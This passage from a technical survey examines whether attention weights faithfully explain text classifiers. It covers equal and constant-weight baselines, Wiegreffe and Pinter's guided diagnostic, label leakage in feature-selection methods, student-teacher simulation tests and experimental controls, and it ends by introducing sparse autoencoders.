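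In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) use a similar idea to defend attention. They extracted "efficient attention", a version of the weights that still sums to one, from the base models and trained adversaries in Wiegreffe and Pinter's set-up. They report that the base and adversarial versions are nearly the same, which would mean that the original and adversarial weights share a common core that provides the explanation. But by a second measure in their appendix, the distance between the two cores ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 on the four datasets, which isn't obviously negligible.

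A shared core may also explain very little. In the three-position example, the weights 0.5, 0.5, 0 and the weights 0, 0, 1 have the same core, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, which gives the right output but doesn't single out any position. Naim and Asher also find that efficient attention tends to be close to uniform in their experiments. Their proof that the core never has negative weights is wrong, because with the scores from the three-position example, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a core of about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33.

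Even if only one set of attention weights could give a prediction, those weights wouldn't show what the model does with the vectors afterwards. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for gradient and LIME explanations of a one-layer transformer. Both formulas include the final layer's parameters, which attention weights leave out. If the final layer cancels a word's vector, LIME's weight for the word is close to zero, however much attention the word received. The analysis covers only one layer, but more layers would give the model more chances to cancel or reverse a word's effect.

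Recent experiments on language models mostly test what happens when attention changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention that several small models paid to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", expecting this to help the models retain context. The weights on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, possibly harmed the larger one, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out on a fourth model. This is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter, because the change was modest and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions back but measured its effects at distances of 40 to 90 positions.

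*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that instead switch off whole attention heads. In one, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time. Most of these removals made little difference, and the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important. These experiments test which heads a prediction depends on, not which words, and a head may seem unimportant only because another part of the model can do the same job.

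Attention can still help to predict which parts of the input matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attributions based on raw attention had been accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others. Its method learns how to use the weights from different heads to predict how deleting earlier tokens would change the model's output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar method for a model that reasons about images. For each head, it averages the attention from a stretch of the model's text to a region of the image, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A predictor then uses these numbers to estimate how much the text would change if the model couldn't attend to that region. Both methods use attention as an input that takes little compute to obtain, and their predictions are judged against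 the effect of removing part of the model's input.

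## Replacing part of a model with a simpler part guided by the explanation

When an experimenter overwrites a trained model's attention weights, the rest of the model has to work with weights it never learned to use. Experimenters can avoid this by replacing attention with something simpler before training, so that the other parts adapt to it. If the simplified model does as well as the original, the task didn't need attention.

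### Equal weights for every word

The simplest substitute is a plain average, in which each of the n positions in a text gets a weight of 1/n. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their recurrent classifier again with the weights fixed at these values, and compared its F1 with that of the base model:

| Task | Average length in tokens | Learned weights | Equal weights |
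|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or not, from hospital records | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Chronic or acute anemia, from hospital records | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb film reviews | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST film-review sentences | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News, business or world news | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made a clear difference on the diabetes task and almost none on AG News. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped AG News and the newsgroup posts from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case. The result also weakens part of the case against attention as explanation, because *Attention is not Explanation* used the same datasets. If equal weights serve a task as well as learned ones, we should expect a search to find other weights that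 preserve the output.

A model may rely on attention even if it could have learned the task without it. On IMDb, Vashishth and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 90.7% by 0.8 points when they trained a model with equal attention weights from the start, but by 6.3 points when they imposed equal weights on a model already trained with attention. The corresponding losses on AG News were 0.1 and 0.7 points, so AG News is a poor test of attention on either measure. The trained IMDb model depended on attention weights that the task hardly required, though some of the 6.3-point loss may only reflect that the model wasn't trained with equal weights.

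Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (*Why Attention is Not Explanation*, 2020) accept the equal-weights result as a practical limit on explaining predictions by attention. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they also argue that a causal claim about one part of a system requires an intervention that changes that part while holding the other causes fixed. Retraining lets every parameter change, so by their standard it can't establish what the attention weights did in the original model.

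A large loss of accuracy can be misleading too. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, training with equal attention weights cut accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among the three answers would achieve. Vashishth's team used a model in which separate encoders read the two sentences, and the final layer receives only a weighted average of the vectors from the first. The second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights, so equal weights remove its influence completely. The loss shows that the model needs its attention weights, but not that they pick out the right words.

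Attention weights may be poor explanations even when attention improves a model's predictions. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports that attention substantially improved recurrent models on five prediction tasks, but concludes that treating the weights as explanations is unwarranted.

### Constant weights in transformers

In a transformer, many heads put most of their weight on the same positions whatever the text, such as the current token and its neighbours. Equal weights would destroy this pattern, so Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, gave each head the average of its own weights over many texts. The head still mixes information between positions, but in the same proportions for every input. They applied this method, called PAPA, to two sizes each of the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.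 For each of six tasks, they kept the models' other parameters frozen and trained a small classifier on the internal vectors.

Making every head constant lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the same models with normal attention. Making half the heads constant had little effect. The models that did best with normal attention lost the most, which suggests that they used it more.

The average hides large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version with all heads switched off:

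| Task | Normal attention | Constant weights | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Comparing two sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names in a text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

To find names, the model needs some information from neighbouring words, and constant attention weights supply nearly all of it. On sentence comparison, constant weights were barely better than no attention. On SST-2, the classifier scored 0.80 with every attention head switched off, so we can learn little about attention from a small loss on that task.

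Hassid and colleagues suggest that what attention-based explanations describe may not be crucial to these models' success. This is fair for heads whose weights hardly vary, since a heat map from such a head mostly shows which positions get the most weight in every text. It is less convincing as a claim about the models in general, because the new classifier could adapt to the change. Constant weights reduced performance more on filling in masked words, the task these models were originally trained on. Hassid's team think the models were too specialized in that task to adapt, and a transformer trained on a different task did lose less performance.

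More recent work on language models confirms that the result depends heavily on retraining. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) took a model with 124 million parameters and fixed the 25% of heads whose weights varied least between texts. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, rose by about 0.7% when they fixed the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training, and by 8.2% when they waited until training was over. The 0.7% rise shows how little the task needed those heads to respond to the input, while the 8.2% rise is closer to a measure of how much the finished model relied on their doing so.

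Some tasks do need attention weights that depend on the input. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) attributes most of the remaining gap to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Fixed weights can't do this because the position of the earlier occurrence varies from text to text. By contrast, *Why Attention Fails* (2025) reports that transformers forecasting electricity use and road traffic did about as well with equal weights as with normal attention.

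### A simple network with borrowed weights

An equal-weights baseline can show that a task needs attention, but it doesn't show whether the weights a model learned are any good as an explanation. For that, Wiegreffe and Pinter designed a **guided diagnostic**, which imposes the weights on a much simpler network and measures how well it performs:

1. Train the base model, with its recurrent encoder and attention, on the task.
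2. Run it on every training and test text, and save the attention weights it computes for each one.
3. Build a simpler network that handles one word at a time. It turns the vector xᵢ for each word into a new vector hᵢ = tanh(W·xᵢ + b), with the same W and b for every word. Unlike the recurrent encoder's vectors, hᵢ contains no information about neighbouring words.
4. Average these vectors using the saved weights, α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, and train the network to predict the correct label from the average. Training adjusts W, b and the final layer but not the weights.
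5. Run the trained network on the test texts, again with the saved weights, and calculate F1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other weights for comparison.

The imposed weights are the guide weights. In their published code, Wiegreffe and Pinter call the simpler network a bag-of-words model, because word order affects it only through the guide weights.

Suppose the simple network gives "brilliant" and "moving" in the Finch line a score of 6 each and the other seven words 0. With equal weights, the average is 12/9, or about 1.3, and the probability of "positive" is 0.79. If the guide weights put 0.3 on each of the two words, the average is 3.6 and the probability is 0.97. If they put only 0.01 on each, the average is 0.12 and the probability is 0.53. This network can't copy information about "brilliant" to a position with a larger weight, as a recurrent encoder might have.

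Wiegreffe and Pinter compared four sets of guide weights: equal weights, weights the simple network learned itself, the base model's weights, and those of the trained adversary, which imitates the base model's predictions with different attention. The last row of the table gives the F1 of a program that always answers "positive", which isn't from their study but is calculated from the number of test texts in each class.

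| Guide weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| (Always "positive") | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did best with the base model's attention weights, worse with weights it learned during its own training, and worst with equal weights. On IMDb, the simple network with the base model's weights did as well as the base model, which scored 0.902. With those weights, it also did better on every dataset than the recurrent model with equal weights, though by only 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that on these datasets the attention component matters more than the encoder.

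The most impressive result is on diabetes, where replacing equal weights with the base model's weights raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753. In a record of 1,858 tokens, equal weights give each token about 0.05% of the average, so a single mention of insulin would almost vanish. The base model's weights also scored 0.054 higher than the weights the simple network learned for itself, presumably because the base model had learned something from reading words in context that helped it weight the tokens.

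The differences on SST are too small to support strong conclusions. Scores span only 0.012 from equal weights to the base model's weights, or roughly 20 of the 1,725 test sentences, and Wiegreffe and Pinter give no margins of error. Vashishth and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.4% ± 0.5 for the same kind of recurrent model on SST, so a difference of 0.7 points between learned and borrowed weights could easily be chance. Guide weights can also make little difference in a 19-token sentence, since even equal weights give every word about 5% of the average.

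### The adversary's weights as guides

The adversary's weights did much worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. With them, the simple network scored 0.592 on SST, where random guessing would score about 0.50, so most of the useful words must have received little weight. Yet the IMDb adversary did as well as the base model when it used its own encoder, which shows that its weights worked well with the vectors they were trained on, even though they worked badly with separate words.

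Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not a true alternative to the base model's, since a true alternative should have been an equally good guide. Jain later gave a joint talk with Wiegreffe, with whom he had disagreed, and their slides (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*) repeat the finding that the adversaries' weights "don't transfer well".

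However, these were not the adversaries that had matched the base model best. As a guide for every dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the adversary trained with λ, the reward for different attention, set to 0.001. The best-performing adversaries that they report separately had smaller values of λ and stayed closer to the base model's weights:

| Dataset | JSD of the adversary used as guide | JSD of the best-performing adversary |
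|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.623 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.615 | 0.405 |

The diabetes adversary used as a guide had an F1 well below the base model's, so it wasn't a good imitation. Wiegreffe and Pinter give no guided scores for the milder adversaries, which might have been much better guides. The experiment therefore shows that some extreme alternatives make poor guides, but it doesn't show that every alternative with the same predictions would.

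Anemia is an exception even among the extreme adversaries, with scores of 0.932 using the adversary's weights and 0.931 using the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of the anemia records are positive and that positive hospital records tend to contain a few words that indicate the diagnosis, so other weights that work are hard to find. As a result, the anemia adversary stayed closer to the base model than the others.

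That account is plausible but incomplete. A JSD of 0.576 is equivalent to moving 83% of the weight, close to the 89% on IMDb, where the adversary's weights were a very poor guide. Text length may help explain the difference. If 17% of the weight stays on a few informative words in a record of 2,188 tokens, those words still get far more weight than they would if all tokens were weighted equally. This would also fit the diabetes result, where the adversary's weights were worse than the base model's but better than equal weights. In a short SST sentence, equal weights already give each word a sizeable share, so an adversary's weights can easily be worse.

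### From useful weights to a faithful explanation

In their conference slides for *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three things to expect of attention if it is a faithful explanation: the model should need it, it should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should work out of context. They take a high guided score as a sign that the weights capture a relationship between inputs and output. Spelled out in full, an argument from that score to faithfulness would run as follows:

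1. The trained versions of the simple network differ only in their guide weights, so the weights account for the differences in F1.
2. The simple network handles words separately, so guide weights help it by emphasizing words that indicate the correct label.
3. The base model's weights give a higher F1 than equal weights or weights the simple network learns for itself.
4. So the base model's weights emphasize words that indicate the correct label.
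5. The base model used the same weights to compute its own output.
6. So the base model based its output on those words.

Step 4 is about the weights and the task, while step 6 is about the base model. The results for diabetes and IMDb are good evidence for step 4, if the weights don't help the simple network in some other way. Wiegreffe and Pinter mostly claim no more than this, writing that the weights encode a measure of word importance "which is not model-dependent". That makes the weights useful to someone studying the task, but faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and one particular model.

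Step 6 doesn't follow from steps 4 and 5, because the base model applies its weights to the encoder's vectors, which mix information from different words. In the Finch line, the vectors at "brilliant" and "moving" could carry mostly information about "finch". The base model would then be relying on the surname, and step 6 would be false. Step 4 would still be true, because "brilliant" and "moving" are good evidence of a favourable review, so the same weights would guide the simple network well.

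Step 6 would be safer if each vector mainly represented its own word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) attributes the weak link between vectors and words to ordinary training, which rewards only the correct label for the whole text. One remedy it proposes is to also train the encoder to predict words, so that the vectors keep more information about their words. The guided diagnostic could then provide more information about which words the base model used, but only for models trained this way.

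The diagnostic also scores the simple network against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg say tests of faithfulness should not do. If the base model wrongly classifies a review as negative and the simple network correctly classifies it as positive, the simple network's F1 score goes up even though the two disagree. Training the simple network on the base model's outputs, including its mistakes, and scoring it by how often the two agree would better measure how well the weights account for the base model's behaviour.

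*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a similar test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher, with the teacher's explanations as extra information during training. The score is how much they improve the student's predictions of the teacher's outputs on new inputs, which come without explanations. Withholding explanations at that stage prevents the student from getting the teacher's answer from them, whereas the guided diagnostic supplies its weights for the test texts too. Of the explanation methods compared, attention helped students the most. The score is better evidence about the teacher than F1 on the correct labels, but an explanation can also raise it by pointing the student to words that tend to occur with the teacher's outputs, whether or not the teacher used them.

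*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the student test to a model that answers questions, testing the student on altered versions of the text and question. It also compares the results with those from a judge that evaluates the explanations without the student's training. For feature attributions put into words with a template, the student's and judge's results had a weak or negative rank correlation, so explanations that helped the judge didn't reliably help a student learn to imitate the model.

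## How a guided test can fail a good explanation or pass a bad one

A low F1 in the guided diagnostic is evidence that a set of attention weights is unfaithful only if the simple network could have used faithful ones, and a high F1 is evidence that the weights are faithful only if unfaithful ones would have scored lower. The test relies on both assumptions, and either can be false.

### Faithful weights that fail

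Take four two-word reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A recurrent base model has already read "not" when it gets to "good", so its vector at "good" can carry the negation. Suppose its attention always puts 0.1 on the first word and 0.9 on the second. The final layer gives the vector at "good" a score of +4 after "very" and −4 after "not", does the reverse for "bad", and gives the first word 0. For "not good", the weighted sum is 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, so the probability of "positive" is 0.03. The model gets all four reviews right, and the weights correctly show that it relied on the vector at the second word. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other small examples below.)

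The guided network has to give "good" a single score, whatever comes before it. Let v, n, g and b be its scores for "very", "not", "good" and "bad". With the base model's weights, it needs:

- 0.1v + 0.9g > 0 and 0.1n + 0.9b > 0 for the positive reviews
- 0.1n + 0.9g < 0 and 0.1v + 0.9b < 0 for the negative reviews

Adding the inequalities for the positive reviews gives 0.1(v + n) + 0.9(g + b) > 0. Adding those for the negative reviews gives the same sum, but less than 0. These contradict each other, so the network can get at most three of the four reviews right, however long it trains. Equal weights lead to the same contradiction, so the base model's weights look no better than equal weights.

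Whether this is a false failure depends on what the weights are supposed to show. They accurately show which vector the model relied on. But a reader who treats them as a heat map of words would see "good" highlighted as the basis for a negative verdict and "not" nearly left out, so for that reader the failed test is a useful warning.

### Other reasons for a low score

The simple network fails on "not good" because it cannot combine words. A larger network could learn pairs of words, but it would also depend less on its guide weights. On the diabetes task in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replacing equal weights with the base model's raised the simple network's F1 by 0.349, while learned attention raised the recurrent network's by only 0.069. A larger network therefore tests context-dependent weights more fairly, but it also makes good weights harder to tell from bad ones.

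Poor training can also lower the score. With equal weights, each token in a long hospital record has only a tiny share of the average, so training changes the network's response to that token in small steps. The low score for equal weights on the diabetes task may be partly due to training that stopped too early. A base model that spread its attention over hundreds of words would have the same problem.

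Skewed classes make F1 unstable. Only 319 of the 1,614 diabetes test records are positive. If the simple network correctly flags 100 of them and wrongly flags 50 other records, its F1 is 0.43. If a slightly lower threshold for predicting diabetes raised those counts to 220 and 150, its F1 would be 0.64, although its accuracy would rise only from 83% to 85%. A difference in F1 can therefore come from where the network's threshold happens to be.

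Guided scores can also differ by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter used eight random seeds to study how heat maps vary, but they give only one guided score for each set of weights. Their appendix roughly indicates how much scores can vary. Three diabetes adversaries, trained with nearly identical settings and equally far from the base model's weights, had F1 scores of 0.779, 0.769 and 0.770. Those models are recurrent, and simple networks may vary by more or by less. Without repeated runs, though, a gap of 0.01 between two guided scores is weak evidence. On anemia, the guided scores for the base model's weights and the adversary's differ by 0.001, which amounts to one or two records.

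### Weights that give away the answer

The simple network can classify all four two-word reviews correctly if all the weight is on "very" in "very good", on "not" in "not bad", and on the adjective in the negative reviews, "not good" and "very bad". It can then learn that "very" and "not" are positive and that "good" and "bad" are negative. These rules give a perfect F1, but they are absurd as an account of English or of the base model.

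The same trick works on long reviews, nearly all of which contain both "the" and "of". Suppose all the weight falls on "the" when the base model's verdict is positive and on "of" when it is negative. The simple network learns a score of +5 for "the" and −5 for "of". On a new review, the weighted word determines the score, so the network gives the base model's verdict a probability of 0.99. Its F1 therefore equals the base model's, even if the base model based its verdict on the adjectives.

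A reader might never notice such a code, because the heat map would still show mostly adjectives. Suppose "the" gets a weight of 0.15 and "of" gets 0.05 in positive reviews, the reverse in negative ones, and the adjectives always share the other 0.8. If the network scores "the" at +30 and "of" at −30, the two words contribute 0.15 × 30 − 0.05 × 30 = 3 in a positive review, which is enough for a probability of 0.95 that the review is positive.

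This is label leakage, as in L2X's single-pixel explanations of digits, and it could have contributed to the best guided results. On IMDb, the simple network scored 0.017 higher with the base model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model computes its weights from vectors that contain context, so the weights may pick out better words or encode part of the verdict. We can't tell which from the F1 score. The adversaries are evidence against a general leak. They are also recurrent and reach similar verdicts, yet their weights were poor guides on IMDb and SST. On anemia, the adversary's weights were a good guide, which leakage could explain.

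### Training that favours leakage

In the guided diagnostic, nothing in the base model's training encourages a code that another network could read later. Select-then-predict methods are more at risk of developing such a code, because the selector and the predictor train together and a shared code helps both. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalizes every feature selected, then the best solution never selects more than one feature per example. The position of that one feature is enough to encode the label. If the selector can pick more features, there are enough possible patterns to encode its degree of confidence too.

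L2X's single pixels are the extreme case, but other jointly trained methods also encoded the answer in their selections. INVASE's predictor labelled 93.1% of handwritten digits correctly. With the same selections, EVAL-X's evaluator, which can't learn the code, labelled 50.3% correctly. For BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X, the figures were 92.8% and 56.9%. BASE-X seemed to signal some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none, so even an empty explanation can reveal the label. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X's evaluator, not far above chance.

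A leak can also hide one cause while the rest of the explanation is sound. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or above. They call temperature a switch feature, because only the range it falls in matters. Their proof that joint training can drop such a feature runs roughly as follows:

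1. Temperature always affects the profit, so a correct selector includes it every time.
2. Another selector leaves it out whenever the weather is warm, and the program puts a zero in its place.
3. The predictor learns to treat that zero as a sign of warm weather.
4. Its predictions are as good as before and the explanations are shorter, so training favours the selector that leaves temperature out.

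Explanations can therefore omit a switch feature at least as often as its value falls in its most common range, with no loss of accuracy. The switch was positive in half of the test data, so it could be missing from at least 50% of explanations. INVASE found the switch in about 51% of examples and L2X in about 58%. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, or rule out a worse one. When Ellinson's team gave the features a correlation of 0.1, INVASE found the switch in only 5.9% of examples in a single run.

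Their own method, Hide&Seek, fills the gaps with random values from the data, which makes the gaps hard to recognize. In the median run, it found the switch in every example, as did REAL-X. But a method without leakage can still select the wrong features. In the switch tasks on credit-card records with highly correlated features and artificial labels, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

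Leakage can also come from outside the model. LIME and SHAP explain one label at a time, so an experimenter who asks them to explain the correct label leaks the answer into the explanation. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes include "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. They tested heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries, and found that for many methods the top-ranked part of an input predicted the correct label better than the whole input. They also prove that a method with no access to the correct label can't do this on average. Attention has no such access, but anyone who uses LIME or SHAP scores as guide weights should have them explain the base model's own output.

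### Telling leakage from evidence

"Brilliant" and "the" can both help a simple network predict the verdict, and the difference is in where the information comes from. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this precise. Let v be the selected positions, a the values found there, and E = 1 if the method selects exactly those positions. The explanation is encoding if, with more than zero probability, it selects inputs for which

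P(y | x_v = a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

In words, the method's choice of inputs gives information about the label y that the inputs themselves don't. Suppose half of all reviews that contain "the" are positive, but all of those in which the method highlights "the" are positive. The probability of a positive label is 1 given that "the" is highlighted and 0.5 given only that it appears, so the explanation is encoding. If 80% of reviews with "brilliant" are positive and the method highlights the word wherever it occurs, both probabilities are 0.8 and the highlighting adds no information about the label.

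Encoding explanations can look sensible. Puli's team imagine reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A method could infer from "not great" that the verdict is negative, then highlight "terrible", which is usually a stronger sign of a bad review. A reader would find that convincing, although the word describes the day. If half the reviews that begin this way go on to praise the film, a reader could learn little about the verdict from "terrible" alone, but could infer it from the fact that the method highlighted that word.

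This definition of encoding refers to inputs and labels but not to the base model, so it isn't a test of faithfulness. A method that highlights the first word of every review never encodes anything, because its choice never varies, but it is almost certainly unfaithful. An explanation can also encode even though what it says is true, as with the classifier that calls any review with "finch" positive and otherwise counts favourable words. If a method correctly highlights "brilliant" in a review without "finch", its choice also reveals that "finch" is absent, which makes a positive verdict less certain. The definition does guarantee that a non-encoding explanation contains all the informative inputs that determined its selection.

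Puli and colleagues also examine whether existing tests can detect encoding. They use three coin tosses, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation that names a when c is heads and b when c is tails is encoding, because its choice depends on c but it doesn't name c. ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score, because the remaining coins don't predict the label once the named one is removed. EVAL-X does better, because an encoding explanation can never get its highest score. But if explanations may name only one coin, none can reach that score. EVAL-X's evaluator would then be right 90% of the time with the encoding explanation, compared with 70% for one that always names a and 50% for one that always names c.

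An experimenter can exploit this weakness deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes "explanations" made of the words in each text that are most typical of the label the model gave. They used no other information about the model. At every length from 10 to 100 tokens, they scored too high for EVAL-X to flag them as encoding. Weights built the same way would probably also do very well in the guided diagnostic, whatever the base model had relied on.

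Puli's team proposed a score, STRIPE-X, that builds on a direct measure of how much information the selection adds to the values. This measure is zero only when an explanation isn't encoding, and it is about 0.15 bits for the coins. They proved that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, and used it to find encoding in explanations that language models produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

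### Correct labels or the base model's outputs

F1 on the correct labels can differ a lot from agreement with the base model's outputs. Suppose the base model and the simple network each get 90 reviews out of 100 right. They agree on all 100 reviews if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if they have no mistakes in common. On IMDb, where the classes are balanced and both models had an F1 of about 0.90, their agreement could be roughly 80% to 100%, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't report the actual figure.

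Measuring agreement still doesn't detect leakage. In the example with "the" and "of", the weights pass on the base model's verdicts, including its mistakes, so the two models would agree on every review.

### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues' student–teacher design in *Evaluating Explanations* measures agreement and also guards against leakage, because the student gets explanations only during training.

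For sentiment analysis, the teacher was a BERT model that labelled 93.5% of IMDb reviews correctly. Each explanation marked 10% of the tokens in a review. The students used these marks in one of two ways. In attention regularization, training pushed the student's attention towards the marked tokens. In multitask learning, the student predicted both the teacher's label and which tokens were marked. The score is the percentage of new reviews to which the student and teacher give the same label.

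The team also included a deliberately leaky explanation, which marked the first tenth of the review if the teacher's verdict was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. The table shows some of the results. The students in the 1,000-review column used attention regularization, and the others used multitask learning.

| Explanations in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, 8,000 reviews | Recurrent student, 4,000 reviews |
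|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 94.9 | 71.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
| Leaky code | 82.8 | 93.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 95.0 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.6 | 78.1 |

The leaky code would get a perfect score in a test that supplied it along with the new reviews. In this test, it made the BERT students worse. Attention helped them most, followed by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attention also did well for the recurrent student in the last column, which has no attention of its own, so that result doesn't come from a match between the explanation and the student's design.

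Pruthi's team conclude that a student given leaky explanations does no better than one given none. The last column is an exception, because the leaky code raised the student's agreement by 6.3 points. Random tokens raised it by 4.7, so most of the 7-point gain from attention may have come from having an extra task to learn. With 8,000 reviews the exception largely disappeared, and agreement was 85.1 without explanations, 85.7 with the code and 88.3 with attention. Random and leaky explanations are therefore better baselines than no explanation.

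The design can also fail a good explanation. A student benefits only from what carries over to other reviews, so a true explanation of an unusual verdict may get no credit. The result also depends partly on the student. Across different students and training methods, the rankings of explanation methods had an average Kendall's τ of 0.52, which is moderate agreement. Thirty crowdworkers also took the student's role, studying reviews with explanations and then predicting the teacher's verdicts on new ones. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

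A judge that reads explanations can rank them differently from students, as Hong and Roth found for feature attributions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). The judge, a language model, read an explanation of another model's answer to a question about a passage, then predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the judge's rate of exact matches by 10 to 17 points, depending on which of three models it was predicting. Hong and Roth argue that the rankings differ because the judge only has to use the information on the spot, while a student needs a pattern it can learn. With three models and two measures of accuracy, each correlation between the judge's and the students' gains is computed from about six pairs of numbers. That is enough to show that the two tests can diverge, but not how often they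 do.

Another of their results is relevant to false passes. Llama's written reasoning raised the judge's exact matches by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. So about three quarters of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage and the questions rather than about Llama.

### Controls

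An experimenter can catch training faults by testing an explanation already known to be good. The simple network that learned its own weights on the diabetes task is a convenient source, because it handles each word separately. It scored an F1 of 0.699, and a fresh copy with those weights imposed should score about the same. If the copy falls well short, the fault is in the training or the scoring. Damaging a good explanation step by step also helps. Pruthi's team did this with passages that human annotators had marked as reasons for their own verdicts, and found a correlation of −0.72 between the amount of damage and the student's performance.

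Shuffling the weights within each text keeps their sizes but breaks their connection to particular words. If the shuffled weights guide the network nearly as well, the original score came from having a few large weights rather than from which words had them. A related control, modelled on the blurred heat maps of Song and colleagues, blurs or sharpens the weights by a fixed rule that ignores the model. If F1 rises, better information about the model can't be the cause.

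Shuffling doesn't expose leakage, because it destroys a code along with everything else. Puli's definition suggests a more direct check, which is to take a common word such as "the" and compare the base model's predictions on all texts that contain it with its predictions on texts where the word has a large weight. A big difference means the weights carry information beyond the word. That information may be legitimate context, as when a model attends to "good" only if no "not" comes before it, so the experimenter still has to look at examples.

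An experimenter can test whether missing context caused a low score by giving the replacement model more capacity in stages, starting with single words, then moving to pairs, short phrases and finally a recurrent network. If the base model's weights start to do better than equal weights once the replacement can handle pairs, the low score probably came from phrases like "not good", whose words have to be read together. If equal weights improve just as much, the improvement comes from the extra capacity.

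Running the test with several random seeds shows which differences are larger than chance would produce. The experimenter should vary the seed for the base model as well as the simple network, since retraining the base model can produce different weights.

Measuring agreement with the base model reveals weights that are useful for the task but don't account for the model's mistakes. The reviews the base model gets wrong are the most informative, because a network that has only learned the task will tend to disagree with the base model on those reviews. The experimenter can also use the weights of a different model trained on the same task. If these predict the base model's outputs just as well, the diagnostic has found words that matter for film reviews but hasn't shown that this model relied on them.

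## Interpretable replacements for the internals of language models

The guided diagnostic of 2019 trained its simple network on the correct labels, so the network could predict them well without behaving like the base model. Language model researchers now train a replacement to reproduce some of the base model's internal numbers, then run the base model with the replacement in place. The replacement is the explanation, because its parts are supposed to be easier to understand than the parts it replaces.

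A **sparse autoencoder** rewrites a layer's activations, the vector of numbers that the layer produces for a token, as a combination of a few features:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations, each d is a direction the autoencoder learned, each z is the strength of one feature for this token, and b is a constant. Nearly all the z's are zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote vectors of 2,304 numbers in terms of 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, such as sentences about deadlines.

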